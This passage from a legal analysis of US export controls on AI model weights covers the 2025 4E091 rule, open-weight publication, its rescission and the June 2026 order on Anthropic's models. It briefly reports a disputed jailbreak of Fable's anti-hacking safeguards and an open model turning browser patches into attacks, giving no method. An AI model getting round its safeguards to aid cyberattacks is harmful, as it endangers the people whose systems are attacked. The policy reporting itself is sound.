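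Transferring the 400-gigabyte file in the running example over six months would require a rate of about 25 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection is much faster, so almost any useful connection to the weights would have needed the narrow interface.

### Weights that foreign developers train abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied 4E091 to some weights that had never been in the United States. It did so through a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that brings foreign-made items under the EAR because of the US technology behind them. Under this rule, weights were subject to the EAR if a plant outside the United States, or a major component of one, had produced them and that plant or component was itself subject to the EAR under certain list entries. BIS explained that advanced chips and servers counted as major components.

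Suppose a French developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a French data center using controlled chips. The weights meet the description in 4E091, and the use of those chips brings them under the EAR. The developer could copy the weights to its own secure facility in Italy under License Exception AIA. To send them to a Brazilian customer, it would need a license from BIS, a US agency, which would review the application under a presumption of denial.

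BIS specified that the entry still covered foreign weights after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each weight with less precision to save space), even if the developer made these changes on uncontrolled equipment.

BIS justified the rule by arguing that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology. It considered their weights as dangerous in the wrong hands as American ones. But its legal reach depended on the hardware, so a developer with equally good chips outside the EAR could have trained the same model without coming under the rule.

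Some foreign groups rent computing power inside the United States. When a US cloud company trains a model for such a group's American subsidiary and hands over the weights, they might not leave the country, but the subsidiary can easily send them to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat this arrangement as a warning sign if the parent was based outside the listed countries. The companies were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. If the weights later went abroad without a license, a provider that had helped with the training might have aided a violation.

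BIS also used the 4E091 threshold in its rules on chips. A foreign company that bought advanced chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that it would get permission before renting them to companies based outside the listed countries for training 4E091 models.

### Foreign employees and remote customers

In case (c), a foreign engineer loads the weights in the United States. This was a potential deemed export because weights were classed as technology, and a worldwide license requirement would have affected almost every AI developer with foreign staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore lifted the requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or another listed country.

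The company in the running example is American, so an Indian or Chinese engineer on its permanent staff could load the weights without a license. The exemption depended on the employer, not the engineer's nationality. Either the employer or its parent company could be headquartered in the United States, so a Chinese engineer would apparently have qualified even at a Chinese company's US-headquartered subsidiary. An engineer working directly for the Chinese company at a US branch office would not have qualified.

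The exemption had two limits:

- It covered "permanent regular employees", a term that the EAR define separately. A visiting researcher or a short-term contractor would not necessarily have qualified.
- It applied only to the regional stability requirement. An engineer whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency was Iranian, Syrian or North Korean would apparently still have needed a license under the anti-terrorism control.

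In case (d), the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. BIS placed no new restrictions on this. It described this choice as part of its strategy of controlling the physical location of weights and chips, which would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models. Its guidelines for approved overseas data centers also let them offer model access through an API. BIS added that it would prohibit such access only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

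This follows fairly naturally from making weights the controlled item. A customer who sends a prompt receives text, and the 400-gigabyte weight file stays where it is. A user in a country of concern could still get dangerous help from the model this way, but the developer could refuse requests, keep its safeguards in place and close the account. It could do none of this once the user had a copy of the weights.

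### From non-enforcement to rescission

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It also promised a replacement "in the future", as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported.

Several headlines at the time, including Nextgov's, described the rule as rescinded. Akin Gump's client note *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* does the same in its title, but its text explains that the Under Secretary for Industry and Security had instructed officials not to enforce the rule. The confusion is understandable, because the department "announced" a rescission in the website version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF version.

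The difference mattered because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one. BIS came close to doing so in early 2026. On February 26 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda described the new rule as rescinding "portions" of the 2025 rule, so it was unclear whether 4E091 would survive. BIS withdrew the new rule on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

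The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, took up the question on May 12, 2026. Its decision, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concerned the Congressional Review Act. Under that act, an agency must submit a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove it. GAO reached separate conclusions about the two parts of the press release:

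- **The planned rescission** was not yet a final action. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the process, and that the 2025 rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime.
- **The decision not to enforce** was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It applied to every company under the 2025 rule, concerned future conduct and changed what those companies had to do in practice.

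Commerce had argued that neither part was final under a test that courts use to decide when someone may sue an agency. GAO answered that this test does not apply to oversight by Congress. It also found that the instruction to enforcement staff was not provisional, since Commerce had not proposed a draft or asked for comments. GAO therefore concluded that the 2025 rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes removing it.

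A company that sent 4E091 weights abroad without a license in early 2026 broke a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to assess their exposure, because the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. The firm also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from dealing in items when they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. Companies could argue in their defense that they had relied on the press release, but it did not license the exports.

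BIS formally rescinded the 2025 rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and stated there that it had never enforced the 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed 4E091. BIS kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips, including the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for chips. The direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it now covers nothing. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

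BIS did not replace the control on weights with another one. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is mainly meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Chip exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. This makes it harder for those companies to train their own frontier weights, but it does not restrict the export of weights that an American developer has already trained.

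Since November 2026, a company that wants to send frontier weights abroad has had to go back to the general definitions of software and technology. BIS can still impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

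## Publication: how open weights fall outside US export control

BIS can require an export license only for items subject to the EAR, and published software and technology generally are not. A company that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore needs no export license, however capable the model is. This was true while 4E091 was on the control list and still is. It is less clear what counts as publishing and how far BIS could narrow the exemption.

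### The test for published items

The test is in section 734.7 of the EAR. In the August 2026 text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". ("Unclassified" here means that the government has not made it secret.) The section gives several examples:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy them
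- libraries that are open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
- posting on a website that is available to the public
- sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to certain people, such as journal editors and conference organizers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it

In case (a), the company posts its 400-gigabyte weight file online for anyone to download, which matches the website example. The test covers both software and technology, so it doesn't matter which the weights are. The file is outside the EAR, so the company needs no license, even for downloads in China.

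In case (d), the company sells access over the internet and keeps the weights private. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order suggests that Anthropic has a plausible defense under section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. This defense looks weak for the weights themselves, because no member of the public could obtain a copy of either model, even though many people could use them.

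### License terms that limit access, use or copying

Many open-weight models come with conditions, and section 734.7 does not specify which conditions count as restrictions on further dissemination.

A **click-through license** asks users to accept terms, and sometimes to give contact details, before they download. The weights probably still count as published, since the subscription example shows that a company can even charge for access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's encryption guidance treats a free smartphone app as publicly available, and such apps often require users to accept terms. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* suggests a stricter reading, describing a website that the public can reach "with no access controls". A form that lets everyone through would be a borderline case on that reading. If the developer reviews applicants and turns some away,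 the weights are hardly available to the public on any reading.

A license can also limit use. Meta, for example, requires the largest companies to ask for a separate license for Llama 3.1. Such a term restricts what people do with the weights but still lets them pass the weights on. The closest rule in the EAR is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, which allows encryption source code to count as publicly available even if people who sell products based on it must pay a royalty. But the rule covers only encryption source code, and an opponent could argue that BIS had to write it because such code would not have counted as publicly available under the general test.

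**Limits on redistribution** are the hardest to reconcile with the test. A license that forbids users to pass on the weights plainly restricts further dissemination. But copyright also stops readers from copying most library books, and the regulation treats those books as published. The test may therefore target secrecy rather than ownership, in which case weights would count as published if anyone can get them from the developer. A company that wants to be sure can let users redistribute the files. Requiring that the same terms go with each copy is probably safe.

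These terms are common. A dataset from the research group Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as open-weight models with restricted use, and several other models as unrestricted. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), some licenses limit both use and redistribution, though these limits can be hard to enforce.

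### The first upload

Suppose 4E091 still applied and the company posted its weights online. Before posting them, it would have needed a license to send them to most foreign recipients. The upload might also seem to be an export that needed a license, because the weights were still unpublished when it began.

Statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggest that publication itself did not require a license. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that the Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so a researcher did not need a license to publish results. Those answers predate the 2016 revision of section 734.7, but the 2025 rule was consistent with them. In that rule, BIS described its policy as allowing developers to publish open weights without a license.

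The exemption does not cover every transfer a company makes before the release. A company that sends the weights to a foreign cloud provider a week early, so that the provider can offer the model on the release date, is exporting unpublished weights. The provision on planned publication does not apply to this transfer, because it covers only submissions to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organizers and researchers doing fundamental research.

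A promise to publish weights also does not count as publication under the US test. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI began selling access to the model on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4. The weights would have remained unpublished until the release.

### Leaked weights

If a thief copies the weights and keeps them private, the weights are still unpublished. In the 2025 rule, BIS listed thieves among the few people who can use a closed-weight model.

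The outcome is less clear if the thief posts the file on a public website. Section 734.7 treats an item as published if it is available to the public, and does not specify who must release it or require that they have the right to do so. On a literal reading, the leak would publish the weights, and the company could then send its own identical copy abroad without a license.

The argument against this reading is that the owner never lifted any restriction, and a thief should not be able to end an export control. 4E091 also excluded some closed models by comparing them with the best published model, so under the literal reading, the leak of one very capable model could have ended controls on competitors' models too. BIS would have had good reason to reject that result. A company whose weights leak should not assume that they are outside the EAR.

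The question may matter less in practice than in law, because leaked weights are so hard to contain.

### Models derived from published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security also excluded some unpublished weights from 4E091, including those of models derived from a published model, for example by fine-tuning. Without this exclusion, a company that fine-tuned a large open model and kept the result private could have needed a license to export the fine-tuned weights, because the operation count included all the earlier training.

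The exclusion had a limit. It did not apply if the additional training took more than the higher of these two amounts:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations
- 25 percent of a reference figure, which was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods

Suppose the company in the running example starts from a published model with 400 billion weights, which another developer trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the reference figure is also 8 × 10²⁵. A quarter of that is 2 × 10²⁵, so the higher amount, 2.5 × 10²⁵, is the limit. The company keeps its new weights private:

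| Additional training | Operations added | Total | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.96 × 10²⁵ | 8.96 × 10²⁵ | No, because the total is below 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | No, because the additional training is within the limit |
| 13 trillion tokens | 3.12 × 10²⁵ | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

BIS gave a different number, 2 × 10²⁵, in the preamble to the rule. With that number, 4E091 would have covered the model with 10 trillion additional tokens, but the number in the regulation, 2.5 × 10²⁵, was the one that applied.

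The 25 percent test was also unclear. The regulation referred to the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry had two notes with that number. One described the reference figure, and the other, a technical note, explained how to count a model's own training operations. The example uses the reference figure. Using the model's own total would give the same three answers here, but not in every case.

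While the limit stood at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the exclusion could matter only for a base model trained with at least 7.5 × 10²⁵, because a company adding training to a smaller model would reach the limit before the total reached 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Adding the full 2.5 × 10²⁵ to that model would have brought the total to less than a third of 10²⁶.

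The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes a stricter approach to encryption. Under its guidance, a product does not become publicly available merely because it includes open-source code. It is a new item, and its maker must evaluate it as a whole. Now that BIS has removed 4E091, this is probably the best guide to the status of a private model based on open weights. The published base model is outside the EAR, but the new weights are not published until the company releases them.

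### Closed models and the best published model

BIS also excluded some closed models unrelated to any open model. It reasoned that no one seeking a model for hostile purposes would divert a closed model if a better one was free to download.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the regulation set the threshold in training operations. The threshold, which is the reference figure from the previous example, was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published model, as measured by benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model was excluded if its developer had used fewer operations to train it. Exporters could rely on government guidance or ask BIS to classify the model.

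The preamble and the regulation can give opposite answers. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capability score, which is 147.4 for xAI's closed model Grok 4 and 148.2 for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. It estimates, very tentatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 would have been free of control under the preamble once Kimi K2.5 came out, but it would probably have stayed controlled under the regulation, because developers could evidently reach the same score with far fewer operations than xAI used.

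The regulation also specified that the reference figure should not fall as algorithms improved. This gave exporters some certainty that an uncontrolled model would not later come under control merely because researchers had found a way to train an equally capable model with less compute.

#### What the exclusion would free in late 2026

If BIS compared capability directly, as in the preamble, the exclusion would now cover some very advanced closed models. According to Willison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all closed models, scored 53. Their developers could have exported the weights without a license once Moonshot AI released Kimi's. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, would have remained controlled.

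Under the regulation, the exclusion's effect would depend on the reference figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an equally capable model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the exclusion would in effect double the threshold in 4E091. If it took fewer than 10²⁶, the exclusion would exempt no additional models, since 4E091 did not cover models below 10²⁶.

The time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one shows roughly how long a control based on capability would last. Several analyses have measured this gap, including Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Another, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public data from those with private data.

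| Source | What it compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

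By the general measures from 2026, the exclusion would free a leading closed model from export control after three or four months. By the cybersecurity result, open models would need another two to four months to match its hacking ability, so a hostile government would still have a reason to steal the closed model. The exclusion has this weakness because BIS specified an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which can hide a lead in one dangerous skill.

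### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS presented its decision not to control open weights as consistent with its general practice, but it also gave reasons specific to AI. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security also listed several benefits of open weights:

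- Small research groups can study the safety of models and develop defenses against risks such as cyberattacks.
- Small companies can build products that need expertise the leading AI developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation apps.
- Governments and independent researchers can examine the models' risks for themselves.

BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks. It referred to a July 2024 NTIA report that President Biden had requested in Executive Order 14110. NTIA had asked for public comments and received 332.

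NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It looked at marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that from closed models and other existing technology. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to keep the option of restricting certain classes of them later. It also advised the government to collect evidence in the meantime, including on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

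This plan has a timing problem, which NTIA partly acknowledged. Evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a developer had built or released a model with the dangerous ability, and developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. NTIA gave the example of Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. The export rules have the same problem because published weights are outside the EAR. A restriction would have to apply before the first upload to be of much use.

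The balance of risks has also changed since January 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The same ability could help defenders test their software. The report therefore does not settle whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, but it is the kind of evidence NTIA wanted the government to collect.

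A US restriction would also have a limited effect on which open-weight models are available. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo. BIS could stop Amazon from publishing its next model, but people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Published files that remain controlled

BIS has already narrowed the exemption for two types of file, encryption software and certain files for making firearms.

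Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets conditions in section 742.15. For source code, the main condition concerns "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. Anyone who publishes such code must email BIS and a second government office the web address or a copy of the code. Publishers who sent the address must write again only if it changes, while those who sent a copy must send a new one each time they update the cryptographic functions. Object code is outside the EAR only if its source code is also publicly available and meets these conditions.

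BIS has long treated encryption differently. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) specified that the official answers on publishing research did not apply to encryption software moved from the list of military items to the Commerce Control List.

BIS could require a similar email from developers who publish weights above a threshold. This would give the government a record of releases without preventing them. The condition for object code would be much more demanding if BIS adapted it to weights, because the closest equivalent of source code is the training code and data, and most developers of open-weight models do not publish all of these.

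The exception for firearm files, which BIS added in 2020, is closer to a ban on publishing without a license. It keeps a file subject to the EAR under the following conditions, according to eCFR:

1. The file is software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), under certain control list entries.
2. Someone has made it available on the internet in an electronic format.
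3. It is ready for use in a machine, such as a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting tool, that makes the firearm, frame or receiver.

The last condition separates a file that a machine can use directly from a drawing or a textbook, which a person would have to study first. Weights would meet a similar condition, because a user can load them into a program such as vLLM and run the model immediately. BIS could therefore add a paragraph to section 734.7 for weights above a threshold. The case for such a rule is less straightforward than for firearm files, because a file for a gun part has one purpose, while the same weights can translate a letter or help with a cyberattack.

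### Bernstein, Junger and the free-speech argument

An export control on published weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents are two 1990s cases about encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The government told both that they needed export licenses.

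A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, so publishing it is speech. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning the government could stop speech before it took place. Courts are especially suspicious of such restraints, and the panel found that this one gave officials too much discretion and publishers too little protection.

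In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

The cases give publishers of weights limited support. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before a rehearing took place. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to a lower court because of the same changes. It also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects object code.

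#### Do weights express anything?

The argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them to share their findings, and other researchers study them to learn how models work. A license requirement would prevent this exchange, as one did with Bernstein's code.

The usual reply is that weights are functional rather than expressive. A programmer chooses each line of source code and expects other people to read it, whereas nobody chooses 400 billion weights one by one or reads them to learn what the developer thinks. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar argument about encryption in section 742.15, where it explains that it controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt information, not for any informational value. It could describe weights in the same way, since its main concern in 2025 was what people could do by running them.

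The reply is fairly strong for the typical user, who downloads weights only to run them, but weaker for a researcher who publishes them as part of a scientific result. Few people can read a musical score and even fewer can learn anything from a weight file, but some specialists do analyze weights.

The government would also find it awkward to argue in court that the informational value of weights is irrelevant, because in 4E091 it classified them as technology, which the EAR define as information. Classifying them as software, or giving them a special definition like the one for encryption, would avoid this contradiction.

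### The limit on sanctions over informational materials

The government could also try to restrict weights through economic sanctions. The Treasury Department runs most US sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and nationals in an emergency. Congress limited this power in the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs.

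The Harvard Law Review essay compares this limit with the EAR's exemption for published items and says both reflect First Amendment values. But the limit does not apply to the EAR, which BIS writes under a different statute.

Open weights might qualify as informational materials. The Treasury's exemption covers materials that already exist, which is true of a finished weight file but not of an answer that a model writes on request. The main difficulty is again whether weights inform anyone or simply make a program work. The company Legion Legaltech raised the informational-materials argument against the June 2026 order in a lawsuit filed that month. According to the essay, Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs arguably qualify.

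The Berman Amendment could protect a film that a company sells to a single foreign buyer, because it does not require the materials to be free to everyone. It is also harder to change, because only Congress can amend it, while BIS can amend the EAR exemption in section 734.7 with a new rule, as it did for firearm files.

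## Access without transfer: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

When BIS wrote 4E091, it placed no new restrictions on case (d), in which the company sells online access to private weights. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could receive either of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later and did not settle whether a customer who uses a hosted model receives an export.

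### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic built Fable for the general public and added safeguards against its use for hacking. It offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations.

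The June 12 order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for specified transactions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it.

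Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign, so it announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers, including American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

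Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps:

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person | The same |
| June 26 | No license for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required |

The June 26 list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

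The June 30 withdrawal also came with conditions. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers no longer needed a license, but they did not get Mythos back immediately. Anthropic said it had clearance to release Mythos to US organizations and would coordinate with the government on adding others, including international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

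### What the government and Anthropic said about the risk

The June 12 letter referred to a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but it did not describe any evidence for this. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes from a copy of the letter.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way around its safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by this account Anthropic refused.

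Anthropic described the same technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually.

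These accounts differ on the facts and apply different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test, which measures what a model adds to the abilities already available elsewhere, from a capability test, under which a dangerous ability is enough by itself. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good answer to the incremental-risk test but is irrelevant to the capability test. The capability test is easier to administer and lets a government act before an ability has spread, but nearly every advanced model would meet it.

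Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government never raised this. The legal argument depends partly on whether the concern was a jailbreak, which involves what the model outputs to users, or copying, which involves what users can learn about the model.

### The two legal grounds

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act and a section of the EAR.

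50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process required by section 4817(b)(2)(B) before it identified the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

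15 CFR 744.22(b) allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for, or divert it to, military intelligence purposes in certain countries. Mayer Brown considers the risk plausible, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these provisions to require a license for all foreign persons worldwide. Is-informed letters have usually been much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes earlier letters that restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce could argue that a customer in any country might pass its access on to a Chinese agency. That risk would justify checks on customers, but it hardly explains requiring a license for every foreign person, including, for example,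 a Canadian programmer.

The second ground is also limited to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to the EAR, which matters more for case (d). It adds a license requirement to a transfer but does not make other activities count as transfers. Commerce therefore still had to show that Anthropic was exporting an item when it answered a foreign customer's prompt.

Commerce did not rely on 4E091, which was still formally in effect but covered only weights and exempted most foreign employees of US companies.

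### Is the model the controlled item?

The letters named the models themselves, not their weights. To support a ban on foreign customers, this approach needs three premises:

1. The model is an item under the EAR.
2. It is unpublished, so the EAR apply to it.
3. A foreign customer who uses the model receives it.

The first premise is plausible because BIS described AI models as software programs in 2025. Mayer Brown notes, however, that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The second premise is also reasonable because nobody could download either model.

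The third premise is the difficult one because a customer sends text and gets text back while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as giving access to a capability across the border without giving possession of the technology.

If the model is software, the third premise is even harder to defend, because BIS has advised that using software in the cloud does not export it. The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, the form of software that a hosted model most resembles. If the model is technology, Commerce avoids both problems but has to name an item for which the model is necessary, and the letter named none.

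A control on the weights would have been simpler to justify. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But such a control would have applied only to people who handle the weights, such as Anthropic's foreign engineers, and might have kept some of them from fixing the jailbreak.

The June 26 letter suggests that Commerce was not thinking mainly about weights. It allowed more than 100 organizations to use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, but kept the controls on Fable. Both products run on the same underlying model, so a rule about weight files could not easily separate them. They differed in their safeguards and customers, which are features of a service.

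### Is access a release?

Commerce's other option was to treat access as a release of technology, and it appears to have done so in the June 26 letter. Lutnick wrote that safeguards were sufficient "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos, and he permitted this by lifting the license requirement for exports to them.

The theory assumes that the model contains technology or source code, and that using the model reveals it to the customer. The second assumption is hard to accept, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its 2016 rule on definitions that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Someone with a database password has potential access because they could open the files. An ordinary Anthropic customer has even less, since they cannot open the weights unless Anthropic's security fails.

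In the 2016 rule, BIS also explained that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from two provisions. Section 744.6(a)(2) restricted Americans from providing services they knew would help with missiles or chemical or biological weapons in certain countries. General Prohibition 10 covers servicing an item involved in a violation. BIS thus had ways to regulate some services without calling them exports, but the June 12 letter cited neither provision.

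#### The cloud computing opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also answered questions from cloud companies in three advisory opinions, which were still in the *Advisory Opinions* list on its website in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that letting customers store data or run programs on its computers over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the company does not send the customer any commodity, software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. This reasoning does not cover sending a customer unpublished software or manuals.

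In 2011, BIS advised that a cloud company does not need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who can see customers' controlled technology, because the company is generally not the exporter of that technology. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) notes that critics found this hard to reconcile with the concept of a deemed export, and that the advice seems to leave the customer responsible. The opinion would not help Anthropic with its own staff, because the technology on its servers is its own.

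In the case closest to a hosted model, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about an online store whose customers used applications, with all their features, on the store's servers without downloading them. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government agency using certain restricted encryption software. The lawyer DeButts (2014) concluded that companies could serve customers abroad in this way without needing export authorization.

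The government has some answers to these opinions. The company in the 2009 opinion rented out computers and could not see what its customers ran on them, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and can monitor its use. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. And the 2014 opinion says that "there may be export of technology in this context". Commerce could rely on this qualification if it classified models as technology, as BIS had classified weights. But BIS did not explain in 2014 what technology it meant. It may have meant only manuals and instructions, the example it gave in 2009.

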